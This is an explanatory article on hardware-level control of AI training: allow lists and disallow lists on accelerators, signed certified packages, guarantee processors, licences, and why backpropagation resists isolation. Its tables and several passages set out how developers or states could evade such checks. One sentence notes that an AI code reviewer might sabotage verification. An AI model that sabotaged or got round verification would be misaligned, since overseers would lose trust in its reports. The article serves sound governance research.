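# Allow Lists and Disallow Lists for AI Software: Certifying Approved Operations and Blocking Backpropagation

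## The AI software stack and the two kinds of list

An allow list restricts a computer chip to running code that an authority has approved in advance. Under a disallow list, the chip can run anything except operations the authority has specifically forbidden. Researchers who study how governments could limit AI development have proposed applying these lists to accelerators, the chips built for AI arithmetic, the best known of which are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). They usually aim to let the chips keep running existing AI models but prevent their use in producing more powerful ones. As far as public evidence shows, no data-centre AI chip operates under either kind of list today, so arguments for and against them rely on design studies and evidence from related problems.

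### Training and inference

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Llama 70B, a language model that Meta has released for download, has about 70 billion. Inference is running the model with the weights fixed. Text goes in, the calculation runs from the network's first layer to its last, and a prediction of the next piece of text comes out. Training is changing the weights to improve the model's performance. In each training step, the chips run the model on a batch of examples, compare the output with the desired output, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. Backpropagation computes how each weight affects that error, working from the output back to the input.

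A training step begins with essentially the same computation as inference. A disallow list that allows inference can therefore block only the later parts of the step, either the backward computation or the weight update.

### One matrix multiplication, from framework to chip

Several layers of software, together called the AI software stack, sit between a developer's program and the chip. Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication, so one multiplication is enough to show what each layer does. Suppose a developer working in PyTorch, a widely used AI framework, writes the line `y = x @ W`. Here `x` is a table of data with 512 rows and 8,192 columns, `W` is a table of weights with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, and `@` means matrix multiplication.

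The line specifies an operator, which is a mathematical step the framework has named, but not how to carry it out. PyTorch checks that the shapes fit and that the data are in GPU memory, then calls the GPU version of the operator. During training, PyTorch also records the step so that it can later run backpropagation through it.

A compiler may then take a longer stretch of the program, merge neighbouring operators so that intermediate results do not have to be written to memory and read back, and generate new kernels for the merged steps. A kernel is a small program that carries out one or more operators on a particular kind of chip. The same framework code can produce different kernels if the compiler version or the size of the data changes, which makes kernels harder to approve in advance.

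Without a compiler, the call usually goes to a library. Nvidia's cuBLAS contains many ready-made kernels for matrix multiplication, and a routine selects one based on the shape of the tables, the number format and the chip model. A typical kernel divides the result into tiles of, say, 128 by 128, which makes 256 tiles in this example. For each tile, a separate group of the chip's threads loads the necessary strips of `x` and `W`, multiplies their entries, adds up the products and writes out the tile. The whole matrix multiplication takes about 34 billion individual multiplications.

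The program sends the kernel to the chip through the driver, the software that controls the GPU for the rest of the computer. The driver loads the kernel's machine code and queues a command to start it, along with the memory addresses of the three tables. Some kernels arrive in an intermediate form, and the driver finishes translating them. Below the driver is the firmware, which runs on small control processors within the accelerator and manages its start-up and routine internal operations. The arithmetic units receive a stream of instructions to load, multiply, add and store. These instructions carry no labels for weights or training, and backpropagation arrives largely as more matrix multiplications.

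An authority could apply a list at any of these layers.

| Layer | What a list there could name | How a developer could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Operators and functions by name, including the call that starts backpropagation | Edit the framework or use a different one |
| Compiler | Patterns in a whole sequence of operators | Skip the compiler and write kernels by hand |
| Library | Individual ready-made kernels | Supply a kernel from outside the library |
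| Driver | The machine code of any kernel on its way to the chip | Alter or replace the driver |
| Firmware and chip | The same machine code, and the driver itself | Defeat the chip's own security |

Further down the table, a list is harder to avoid, but the code is harder to interpret. This is a bigger problem for a disallow list than for an allow list. With an allow list, people can study the source code beforehand, and the chip only has to check that the code it is about to run is the approved version. With a disallow list, a mechanism has to recognise forbidden operations in machine code whose writer may have disguised them. A disallow list is therefore easiest to write at the top of the table, where it is also easiest to evade. This follows from how the stack works, but how hard it is to recognise forbidden operations in practice is an empirical question.

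The forum post *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?* proposes a check at the driver level, as part of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its GPUs. A GPU would load a model only if the model had a safety certificate, similar to the website certificates that browsers check. According to the post, this should hold because newer GPUs tend to work only with recent versions of CUDA. That seems fair for owners who install Nvidia's software unmodified, but much less so for owners willing to modify it. One commenter preferred a check built into the chip, as in Apple's phones. The proposed list would name models instead of operations, and its simplest version would allow only the weights a developer originally published. The post acknowledges that this would also block researchers and hobbyists with harmless modified versions, and suggests limiting the rule to dangerously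 powerful models.

### Denying by default

Computer security has long preferred allow lists. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for mechanisms that control which programs can access which stored information. One principle, "fail-safe defaults", is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion". They credit it to E. Glaser in 1965. A program starts with no access, and the system specifies the conditions under which it gets some.

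Much of their argument is about what happens when designers forget something. In a permission-based system, a legitimate user is refused access and complains, and somebody fixes the mistake. In an exclusion-based system, access stays open, and the gap may go unnoticed because ordinary users seldom attempt improper access. They add that in a large system, some objects will always get too little thought. The argument carries over fairly directly to AI chips. An engineer whose kernel is missing from an allow list gets an error message the same day. But if a disallow list omits a variant of backpropagation, the training run succeeds, and the people running it have no reason to report the fault.

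Another of the eight principles, "complete mediation", requires a check on every access to every object. A list in a library doesn't meet this requirement, because programs can send kernels to the chip without going through the library. Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about data on shared computers, so applying their principles to the code on an accelerator is an extension. They also offered the principles as warnings, not absolute rules.

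Security practice has since made much the same extension for ordinary software. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the older names "whitelist" and "blacklist". Antivirus software blocks known bad activity and permits everything else, while application whitelisting permits known good activity and blocks everything else. According to the guide, whitelisting can be significantly more effective against unknown malware, which matters because attackers increasingly tailor malware to its target. NIST's general catalogue, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020, amended August 2025), includes both approaches. One control, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *CM-7(5) Authorized Software — Allow-By-Exception* and marked there for moderate and high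 security baselines, calls for a "deny-all, permit-by-exception" policy. Its counterpart, reproduced by the Aerospace Corporation's space-security resource SPARTA, calls for "allow-all, deny-by-exception". Both controls require the organisation to keep reviewing and updating its list.

Allow lists take work to keep up to date. Sedgewick and colleagues find them more practical on centrally managed machines with a consistent workload, such as a public kiosk that runs a web browser and little else. They warn that organisations will need dedicated staff, and that an allow-list product may be unsuitable if administrators have to switch it off to install security updates. They consider the publisher's digital signature combined with a cryptographic hash the most reliable way to identify approved software. The hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it adds maintenance because it must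 be replaced whenever the file is updated. By these criteria, a group of servers that runs one AI model for customers all day looks like a good candidate for an allow list, while a research cluster where engineers keep writing new kernels looks like a poor one.

### Code nobody has seen before

The two lists differ mainly in how they treat unfamiliar code. If an engineer writes a new kernel that speeds up inference, an allow list prevents it from running until the authority has certified it, while a disallow list lets it run immediately unless the checking mechanism wrongly flags it as forbidden.

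Suppose someone rewrites backpropagation as a set of custom kernels with innocuous names. The allow list also blocks these kernels, without anyone having to work out what they do. The disallow list blocks them only if the mechanism recognises the operation in its new form. Even perfect recognition would not stop a training method that doesn't use backpropagation if the list names only backpropagation. Unfamiliar code therefore burdens honest developers under an allow list and enforcers under a disallow list.

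However, if the authority puts a general matrix-multiplication kernel on the allow list and lets developers call it in any order on any data, they can build much of a training run from approved parts. An allow list keeps out training only if the approval covers the order of the steps and what the program may do with the results, as well as the individual kernels.

### The two lists as a treaty mechanism

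The unit of approval is therefore large in the proposal that puts the two lists side by side. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways for governments to check one another's compliance with an AI treaty. The report dates from November 2024 and was posted as a preprint in June 2025. It includes both lists among the ways to verify that chips at known locations are not carrying out a large training run. Scher and Thiergart chose that goal because the size of a training run is currently a rough proxy for danger and is easier to discuss than danger itself, but they expect the proxy to weaken.

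Scher and Thiergart assume an adversary among the most advanced state actors, with physical access to the chips, spending billions of dollars on AI projects and potentially billions more on defeating verification. They want mechanisms that raise the cost of a violation by several orders of magnitude, for instance by making a prohibited training run take more than 100 times as long, though they allow that weaker measures could still be useful in combination. They think such a state's budget could easily cover a 20 per cent slowdown from disguising training as inference.

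This threat model disposes of most of the table above. A state that controls the machines can edit a framework or swap a library in an afternoon, so a list at those layers is worth little unless something at the chip enforces it. For both lists Scher and Thiergart suggest a guarantee processor, a proposed secure processor beside or inside the accelerator that checks workloads against agreed rules. (Their own term is FlexHEG, for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee.)

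Under Scher and Thiergart's allow list, an international authority would certify specific uses of a chip, such as running inference with Llama 70B on a DGX H100, an Nvidia server with eight H100 GPUs. The authority would issue the GPU-level code for each use, and chips would run only code it had approved. Certifying a whole job on a stated machine would close much of the gap that a certified matrix-multiplication kernel would leave open. They rate the feasibility as medium and estimate that it would take 2 to 5 years.

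Their disallow list would block certain training operations, such as backpropagation. They rate it low, at 2 to 15 years, and add that it "may be impossible". They acknowledge that backpropagation is mathematically similar to other operations, but say it may still be possible to isolate and prohibit it with enough control over the stack. This would probably require replacing the AI software stack with approved libraries and restricting developers from writing code outside them, which they call a major engineering endeavour.

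That description is close to an allow list one layer up. Developers confined to approved libraries already work from a list of permitted building blocks, and the disallow list leaves them free to combine those blocks in ways nobody has reviewed. The realistic choice may then be between certifying finished programs and certifying components while policing how they are combined. The second option leaves more room for new work but makes enforcement much harder, which would fit the lower rating, although Scher and Thiergart do not spell out their reasons.

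The numbers are too uncertain to rely on heavily. A "medium" rating means that some technical innovation is necessary but that fewer than 200 experts could probably manage it in a year. "Low" means a very difficult technological project or one that is particularly intractable politically. The time estimates cover design and implementation, and they assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The paper describes these assumptions as very optimistic, expresses low confidence in most of the ratings, and calls them quick, preliminary estimates. Neither list's entry cites earlier work, though several neighbouring entries do. The ordering is probably more informative than the number of years. The allow list has the same estimate of 2 to 5 years as the guarantee processor, which may be because the secure hardware is the slow part.

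A broader entry in the same survey covers software and firmware restrictions, again at medium feasibility and 2 to 5 years. The chip's firmware and attestation (signed evidence from a chip about the code it is running) would together limit the chip to approved functions. Scher and Thiergart say feasibility probably depends on whether the restriction is more of an allow list or a disallow list, but they don't say by how much. One of their examples is a ban on training spread across more than 16 GPUs. This is closer to the stated goal than a ban on backpropagation, which would stop a student's small experiment on a governed chip as well as a frontier training run. However, the 16-GPU limit brings back the problem of splitting a large run into many small ones, which they raise elsewhere in the survey. They see the main difficulty as making such restrictions hold against a determined adversary,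 especially where the chip has no expiring licence to force regular updates.

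## How a list of certified operations would work on a chip

Scher and Thiergart say chips under their allow list would run only code that an authority had certified, but they don't describe the procedure. Most of it could follow code signing, which phone makers and others already use to control what their devices run. Design studies of related mechanisms for AI chips supply some of the details. Those studies mainly cover signing firmware and licences, so applying them to a certified package, meaning a complete approved program for a specified model and server, takes some extrapolation.

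### From source code to signature

A company that wanted to run Llama 70B for customers on a DGX H100 server would first submit its program's source code, its compiler and library versions, a description of the server, and a hash of the weights. Reviewers would check that no part of the program changes the weights and that customers can't run their own code on the server. Both steps are extrapolations from how organisations certify ordinary software.

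AI systems might do some of the code review. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests automated code review at AI companies as one way to verify a ban on certain research. The reviewing system would report only what matters for compliance, so inspectors would not see the rest of a company's code. He notes that outside inspectors would need proof that the right review happens every time, and that the reviewing AI would have to be competent, hard to trick and not trying to sabotage verification.

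This account of compilation is also an extrapolation. Compilation is harder for AI packages than for phone apps. The same framework code can turn into different kernels for different sizes of data, and the server could not compile new kernels while running, so the package would need kernels for every size it will handle. The kernels would also have to be in final machine code for the H100, because any translation by the driver would produce code that nobody had approved. In Scher and Thiergart's proposal, the authority issues the code, so it would probably compile the reviewed source itself, or repeat the developer's compilation and compare the results. Otherwise a developer could submit harmless source code along with a machine-code file that does something else.

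The authority then computes a hash of the finished package and digitally signs the hash with a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce one. If someone changes a single byte of the package, the hash changes and the signature is no longer valid.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives pseudocode for a version of this check with several signers. The device hashes the file, goes through the attached signatures, skips duplicates and signers it doesn't recognise, and accepts the file once it has counted *k* valid signatures from a list of *n* authorised parties. If *k* is three and *n* is five, the file can pass even if two parties refuse to sign. The pseudocode checks updates to the guarantee processor's firmware. Using it for AI workloads is a small extrapolation, because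 the check works the same way on any file.

### The check on the chip

Some of the necessary hardware already exists. According to Nvidia's product brief for the H100, quoted in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024), a separate component authenticates the GPU's firmware before the GPU can start, a process called secure boot. By that description, the H100's secure boot checks the firmware but not the AI programs that run later.

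*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains how an authority could build on secure boot, which ensures that a chip starts only with approved system software, meaning its firmware and operating system. That software can constrain everything the chip does afterwards, so the paper describes "compliance-locked" chips that would block non-compliant workloads. By extrapolation, the approved system software could enforce an allow list by recomputing the hash of each package, checking the signatures and loading the package only if they match.

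The check would have to continue after start-up, because the server's CPU decides which kernel the GPUs run next. Someone who controls the CPU could send approved kernels in an unapproved order or add unapproved ones. For their own scheme, Baker and colleagues assume secure boot on the CPUs as well as the AI chips, and they warn that a compromised CPU could give a compliant chip unlogged instructions. They also suggest that compliant chips require a signed certificate from the other chips in the cluster, in case some of those have been doctored.

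Petrie and Aarne describe a stricter check, which they call static declaration. The developer describes the whole computation in advance, and the guarantee processor checks that description against the rules, then verifies during the run that the chip is following it. This works for a fixed number of inference steps through a dense network, which uses all its weights for every piece of text. It doesn't work for a mixture-of-experts model, because the data determine which parts of the network run, so the steps can't be written out beforehand. An authority could still certify such a model by approving the program that chooses which parts run, including its CPU code, but it would be relying on its reviewers to have understood every path through the program.

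If a check fails, the simplest response is not to run the code. In Petrie's design for licensing, a chip without a valid licence reports an error and performs no computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a more lenient design from the research institute RAND, in which a GPU with an expired licence runs at 1 per cent of its full performance. A chip could presumably treat unsigned code in either way.

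### Updates, old versions and expiry

Even a security fix requires a new signature, so the speed of the authority's review limits how quickly honest operators can repair faults.

Old signatures remain valid unless something cancels them. If the authority signs a package in January and somebody finds a flaw in March that lets users train with it, the package will still pass the signature check in June. Petrie deals with the same problem in firmware using a ratchet, a number in secure memory that can only go up and that sets the oldest version the chip will accept. The owner installs the new firmware and raises the ratchet, and the chip then sends the regulator a signed report of the new value. He warns that one faulty release can remain exploitable indefinitely on chips last updated before it came out, because its version number is above their ratchet. With many certified packages in use at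 once, a chip would probably need a ratchet for each package or a list of withdrawn hashes.

An owner who benefits from the flaw has no reason to install the fix. Petrie and Aarne propose making accelerators stop working unless they periodically receive a new licence. Each licence would specify a minimum software version. Licences can arrive by any channel, so the chips need no internet connection. But if licences last three months, an owner can ignore an update for up to three months. Shorter licences reduce the delay but create more work for operators. For offline chips, revocation in practice means waiting for the current licence to run out.

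### How much each approval covers

An authority could approve single operators, kernels or whole programs.

| Approved unit | What the user can still choose | What the authority has to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, such as matrix multiplication | The code that carries it out, the order of steps, the weights and the data | A fairly short list of mathematical steps |
| Kernel | The order of steps, the weights and the data | Every version of the code, for each chip and many data sizes |
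| Whole program for one model and server | The prompts, and any settings the program offers | Each complete program and every change to it |

A list of operators would be the shortest. Petrie and Aarne suggest a library of pre-defined operations that developers would combine to describe their workloads, and they think relatively few would be enough. Google's AI chips, for example, mainly support operations on tables of numbers, basic arithmetic and a few functions such as exponentials. However, a chip receives machine code, and nothing in that code guarantees that a kernel labelled "matrix multiplication" multiplies matrices. As a general solution, they propose that the guarantee processor recompute a random portion of each result and compare the two. Ideally it would be fast enough to double-check one of the 192 processing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip, which would take about 1/192 of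 the chip's computing power.

A list of kernels avoids this problem, since a hash identifies the exact code. But neither list controls how the user combines the approved parts, so the user could still build much of a training run from them. Petrie and Aarne note that each accelerator in a large job can appear to be doing standard matrix multiplications, and that an observer can identify the job only from the data moving between accelerators.

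Approving the whole program closes most of this gap, but a researcher would need a new certificate to change one layer of the network.

Petrie and Aarne also describe an intermediate option, in which developers can reach the hardware only through a framework with a limited set of functions. Developers write their own programs, but the framework leaves out functions for certain operations and can require developers to declare facts such as the model's size. This avoids false alarms because developers cannot write a prohibited workload. Adapting an existing framework such as PyTorch would be quicker than building a new one, but Petrie and Aarne warn of vulnerabilities in code that wasn't originally designed to be secure. The chip must also reject anything that bypasses the framework, which is the same check that a certified package needs.

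### Weights, inputs and approved models

A program written to run Llama 70B will run any set of weights with the same dimensions. Someone could train a more dangerous model with those dimensions on unmonitored chips, then run it on certified servers without changing the code. To prevent this, the package would have to include a hash of the weights, and the server would have to check the weights against that hash when it loads the model (about 140 gigabytes, at two bytes per weight). This is one reason Baker and colleagues treat verification as identifying models and data as well as code.

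Reviewers would probably care a great deal about the form and size of a certified program's inputs and outputs. If the program accepts and returns large tables of numbers, a user can pass in a model as "data" and get back the results of a computation that the reviewers never considered. Baker and colleagues warn that prohibited weights could be encoded in a cluster's harmless-looking inputs or outputs. A program that takes a limited amount of text and returns text leaves much less room for this.

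Petrie and Aarne address a similar problem in their method for counting the operations used to produce a model: a developer could disguise the results of an earlier training run as outside data. They would require either an auditor to vouch for outside data or a delay before it could be used. If the system stopped each run at 10²⁶ operations and delayed outside data for three months, reaching 10²⁷ by restarting from saved results would take at least 30 months. Small amounts of data could enter without explanation, but the system would log them so that they couldn't add up unnoticed. An inference service would have to rely on this exception for small amounts, because it couldn't delay customers' requests for three months.

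The weights can also be tied to the hardware. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose encrypting a model so that only particular approved devices can decrypt it, with the intended safeguards in place. That protects against copying the model to an unrestricted chip, which an allow list on the certified chips can't prevent.

Scher considers a list that names models rather than code. He imagines a treaty that bans some AI research, under which chips would have to be prevented from running models that could do that research themselves. The treaty body could approve certain models, prohibit certain models, or use another rule such as a size limit. Scher leans towards an allow list, which would block models when it is unclear whether they are dangerous. To prohibit a model, the treaty body has to know that it is dangerous, and current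 tests can't establish an upper bound on what a model can do. A poor score may only mean that the testers didn't find the right prompts or additional training.

The authority still needs grounds for approving the models on the list. Scher mentions removing relevant material from the training data, making a model "unlearn" a skill, training it to refuse, and testing that it can't do the research, but he says all of these currently have serious problems with robustness. An allow list therefore still requires the authority to verify capabilities, but it reduces the number of models to judge, and the authority could start with older ones that people have used for years. Scher ranks this mechanism last of the five that concern the use of declared chips, based on an informal assessment of costs and benefits. He points out that proprietary hardware and software make it hard for a chip to prove which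 model it is running, and that the closest precedent, digital rights management for media and software, has a poor record.

### The guarantee processor and its enclosure

All these checks need something on or near the chip that the owner can't alter. Petrie and Aarne pair the guarantee processor with a secure enclosure, which protects both the processor and the accelerator from physical tampering. The processor is separate from the accelerator partly so that it can be small and simple. Outsiders can audit a small processor more easily than a whole GPU, and its designers can publish the design without revealing the GPU maker's trade secrets.

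The enclosure can be tamper-evident or tamper-responsive. A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that someone has opened it, which is enough for checking claims about past use. To guarantee that future use follows the rules, the enclosure must be tamper-responsive, meaning that it disables the accelerator before an intruder can get around them. In one design, a fine conducting mesh runs through the walls, and breaking it triggers capacitors that destroy parts of the chip with excess voltage. Enforcing an allow list would require a tamper-responsive enclosure, or a tamper-evident one inspected often enough to compensate. Petrie and Aarne think that nation states can probably defeat the best existing enclosures, though the cost per device is hard to estimate. Since Scher and Thiergart assume an adversary with billions of dollars, the enclosure may be the weakest part of the scheme.

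Petrie and Aarne compare four routes for adding such functions to accelerators.

| Route | What changes | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated hardware | The maker builds the guarantee processor into the accelerator's chip or circuit board | Best security and access to data | Takes years, depends on the maker and does nothing for existing chips |
| Retrofitted hardware | Engineers add or replace a part on existing accelerators, such as the network card | Sooner, with less dependence on the maker | Easier for an attacker to separate from the accelerator |
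| Firmware | Small processors already on the accelerator get new firmware | Quick, and runs on the chip itself | The maker must sign it, and a well-timed voltage disturbance can defeat some signature checks |
| Software | A program runs in a protected area of the server's CPU | Quickest | The owner can simply run other software |

The software route can produce evidence of what a server ran, but it can't support an allow list on its own because it can't stop the server from running something else. Petrie and Aarne favour a retrofitted network card because it carries the traffic between servers, so it is well placed to observe a large training run. However, the card presumably wouldn't carry the kernels that a server's own CPU sends to its GPUs. Checking every kernel requires a component closer to the chip, such as what they call an interlock, which sits on the only path by which data and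 instructions enter the accelerator. An interlock also removes the need to trust the accelerator's internal workings.

For integrated hardware, Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with the new functions would displace older ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer begins active work. This includes 1 to 4 years to change all the leading chip designs, which is a rough guess because Nvidia doesn't publish its design schedules. The other 2.7 to 3.9 years is the time it would take for the previous generation to stop being useful at the frontier. That range is based on data on Nvidia chips compiled by the research institute Epoch AI, and it would rise if growth in the stock of chips slowed. The old chips would still exist after that and could run unlisted code, so the estimate is much less relevant to smaller projects than to frontier training.

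A third-party effort costing $10 million to $100 million could be faster. Petrie and Aarne think the result could be deployed in 2 to 4 years, through firmware or retrofitted parts, if it is easy to integrate with current hardware. They call ease of integration the main uncertainty.

### Offline licences and workload certificates

Offline licensing is simpler than an allow list because it does not depend on which operations the chip runs. Petrie's version meters the chip's total use. A licence is a small signed file containing a number of clock cycles, the identity of one chip and a licence number. When the chip starts, it looks for a licence and checks that the identity is its own, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, that the number of cycles is reasonable, and that the signature matches the regulator's public key, stored in its firmware. If all four checks pass,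 the chip records the licence number, adds the cycles to its allowance and counts down as it works. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which is roughly a week at typical speeds for such chips. To stop owners from using a licence twice, he would record used licences in fuse memory, which the chip can write to but never reset. He guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If each licence used one bit, 100 bits would cover less than two years of weekly licences. Each licence would therefore need to last longer, and the regulator would have to wait longer for a refusal to issue a new one to take effect.

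Petrie estimates that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six, and that deployment would be possible within a year. Ansari, who rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale, is more cautious. He considers licence-based attestation near-term if it builds on existing commercial security features, but says it needs research and development if it must withstand a state with physical access to the chips. They disagree less than these assessments suggest, because Petrie accepts that his firmware version is vulnerable to physical attack and argues mainly that such attacks would be difficult to repeat on thousands of chips.

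Workload certificates are nearly the reverse of offline licences. In the scheme of Baker and colleagues, the chip runs the owner's code and signs a record of what it did, such as that particular code and data produced a particular model. When loading a job, the owner declares whether it is training or inference and where in memory the weights and data will be. The system software either checks the declaration against the code and the running job, or signs a log for the verifier to check later. To prevent the owner from discarding an inconvenient certificate, the chip could keep a secure count of the certificates it has issued, or the verifier could compare the computing time on the certificates with the total time the owner's chips must have run.

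Certificates let new code run immediately, which is a considerable advantage over an allow list for research. But someone has to work out what the code did, and the owner may have disguised it. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem.

Baker and colleagues also suggest combining the mechanisms by making licences conditional on certificates, so that chips whose owners report nothing soon stop working. A regulator could renew licences only for owners whose certificates show nothing but approved packages. This would enforce an allow list after a delay, without requiring the chip to block anything immediately.

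Parts of this already exist. Baker and colleagues mention a limited, open-source 2023 version of workload certificates, and Petrie and Aarne refer to a prototype guarantee device that measures power use. These are far from a system that could withstand a hostile state. Baker and colleagues say that without a major preventive effort, on-chip mechanisms will probably have flaws that nobody can repair after manufacture. They estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

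### Who holds the keys

At present, chip makers sign the firmware for their own chips, so whoever holds a maker's private key can change any rule that the firmware enforces. Petrie proposes that regulators sign the licences, partly because chip makers have a conflict of interest. But the regulator's public key would still be stored in firmware that the maker signs, so a thief with the maker's key, or an employee willing to insert a backdoor, could replace it. Baker and colleagues think it may be feasible to revoke the maker's key and transfer approval to the verifying party. Anyone who stole the regulator's private key could also issue valid licences, so Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators.

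Certification could expose secrets that companies and states want to protect. Reviewers need to read a commercial product's source code to certify it, and under a treaty some of them might come from rival countries. The weights are less of a problem because the authority needs only their hash, unless it also wants to test what the model can do, which would require access to the model itself. Baker and colleagues propose doing such tests on protected hardware that runs an agreed program on the secret model and reveals little more than whether the model passed. A jointly secured room or an automated reviewer might help keep the code secret, but an allow list still requires a person or an automated system to understand the program before it runs.

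States would also worry that the guarantee processor itself could spy on them. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues would publish its whole design so that every party could inspect it. Petrie and Aarne add random physical scans to confirm that manufactured chips match the published design and, optionally, processors from several manufacturers that run the same instructions and vote on the result. They also report that the makers of the most secure existing enclosures publish little about how these work, probably because secrecy is common practice in hardware security. A fully open system would have to give up the protection that secrecy provides or find a substitute.

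Another objection is that the authority could abuse its power. It could approve one company's packages faster than another's, or refuse to sign lawful programs that a government dislikes. Scher warns that mechanisms like these could be used for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. An allow list is worse than a disallow list in this respect, because the authority can block a program by leaving its application unanswered, without announcing a ban or giving a reason.

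The usual reply is to require approval from several parties. Petrie and Aarne would let *k* of *n* parties approve updates to the rules, with a larger majority for bigger changes, so that no single party could impose excessive restrictions. That works for new restrictions, but certifying a package grants a permission, so requiring more approvals makes it easier to block. If four of five governments must sign, any two can keep a program off every chip by not signing. If only two must sign, blocking takes four governments, but two careless or colluding ones can approve a program that allows training. An authority could use different thresholds for new rules and new packages, but the trade-off for packages would remain. Ansari also rates multi-party control of training runs as speculative, in part because no prototype exists.

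The authority's power could be limited further. Petrie and Aarne discuss a minimal set of rules that nobody could revoke, under which chips would keep working at reduced speed whatever the authority decided. But if someone found a security flaw in that minimal version, nobody could fix it without the users' cooperation. Baker and colleagues suggest licences that would let other states know which chips were running but not switch them off. A few of the owner's own chips would issue the licences, and the verifying party would monitor all communication with those chips. Governments would probably accept this more easily, since Ansari thinks many states will reject any arrangement that lets one party disable their chips remotely. However, it gives up enforcement, which is the main reason for having an allow list rather than workload certificates.

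Chip makers have their own objections. In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog that its GPUs don't have kill switches or backdoors and shouldn't, because such features would create openings for attackers. Offline licensing is somewhat different, because nobody sends the chip a command and the owner knows the rule in advance, but the result is much the same for an owner whose licence the regulator declines to renew. Petrie thinks manufacturers might agree to licensing if it allowed them to sell to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude. Both the integrated and the firmware routes depend on manufacturers' agreement.

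### Authorization in treaty proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the policies in eight proposals for international AI agreements, which include several kinds of authorization. The most common is approval by an authority before a training run, which appears in four proposals (Scher and colleagues, 2025; Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre; Harack and colleagues). Three include offline licensing through firmware (Al Ramiah and colleagues; Harack and colleagues; Scher and Thiergart). Two would have computing providers check their customers' identities (Al Ramiah and colleagues; Miotti and colleagues), and two would license developers or users (Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre).

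These counts are approximate. Koopmanschap and Barten merge similar policies into broad categories, with no separate category for certified code. They also don't credit Baker and colleagues with offline licensing, although Baker and colleagues discuss it as an option.

Most of these forms of authorization don't involve inspecting a program. Identity checks and developer licences determine who may use the chips, and an offline licence determines whether a chip works at all. Approval before training applies to a particular workload, but it doesn't ensure that the chips run the approved job. A certified package could ensure this, because an authority can sign a training program as easily as an inference program. An allow list could then permit specific training runs while blocking all others.

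## What mathematics says about isolating backpropagation

An authority can certify a program without defining training, as long as its reviewers understand what the program does. But to forbid backpropagation, the authority needs a definition that a chip or compiler can apply to code nobody has reviewed. That definition is hard to write because backpropagation uses much the same arithmetic as the forward computation.

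### Backpropagation with two weights

A network with one input and two weights multiplies the input x by the weight w₁ to get an intermediate value h, then multiplies h by the weight w₂ to get the output y. Let x = 2, w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 0.5, so h = 6 and y = 3. The loss measures the error, here as half the squared difference between the output and the desired output, or target. If the target is 5, the loss is ½ × (3 − 5)² = 2.

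A weight's gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. Backpropagation finds the gradients with the chain rule of calculus, which multiplies the rates of change along a path.

1. The loss changes with y at a rate of y − 5 = −2.
2. Because y = w₂ × h, the gradient of w₂ is −2 × h = −12.
3. By the same formula, the loss changes with h at a rate of −2 × w₂ = −1.
4. Because h = w₁ × x, the gradient of w₁ is −1 × x = −2.

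Both gradients are negative, so raising either weight reduces the loss. Gradient descent multiplies each gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weight. With a learning rate of 0.01, w₁ rises to 3.02 and w₂ to 0.62. The output becomes about 3.74 and the loss falls to about 0.79.

The backward steps are all multiplications, apart from one subtraction to find the error. They reuse the value h and the weight w₂ from the forward pass.

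### The same steps with matrices

A language model uses tables of numbers instead of single numbers. In the multiplication Y = XW from the first section, X has 512 rows and 8,192 columns, and W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns. dY is the table of rates at which the loss changes with each entry of Y, and dX and dW are the corresponding tables for X and W.

The entry of X in row i and column k affects every entry in row i of Y, and its effect on column j is the weight in row k and column j. Adding up these effects gives dX = dY Wᵀ, where the raised T means that rows and columns are swapped. Each weight affects one column of Y in all 512 rows, which gives dW = Xᵀ dY. When each matrix has one row and one column, these are the formulas from the two-weight network.

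Computing dX and computing dW each take about 34 billion multiplications, as many as the forward step. The backward pass therefore takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and a full training step takes about three times as much as inference on the same data.

In this example, computing dX also multiplies a 512 by 8,192 table by an 8,192 by 8,192 table, just as the forward computation does. A matrix-multiplication kernel does the same work whether its tables hold text and weights or errors and transposed weights. Transposing a table is also weak evidence of backpropagation, because transformers, the design behind most language models, multiply by a transposed table during ordinary inference. They do this in attention, the component that relates each piece of text to the others.

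The weight gradient, dW, is somewhat more distinctive. It sums over the 512 rows of data and has as many entries as the weights, about 67 million, compared with about 4 million for Y. A checker could look for results of that size, but a programmer can compute dW in small blocks. Some inference programs also compute products of this form, as discussed under the read-only rule.

### What marks training at each layer

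| Layer | What marks training | How a developer can remove the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | A call such as PyTorch's `loss.backward()`, which starts backpropagation | Write out the backward steps as ordinary operations |
| Compiler | Steps in the program graph that go back through the weights and reuse earlier results | Submit the work in separate pieces, so that no graph contains the whole pattern |
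| Library | Kernels built for backward steps, such as the one for attention | Build the same steps from general kernels, usually at some cost in speed |
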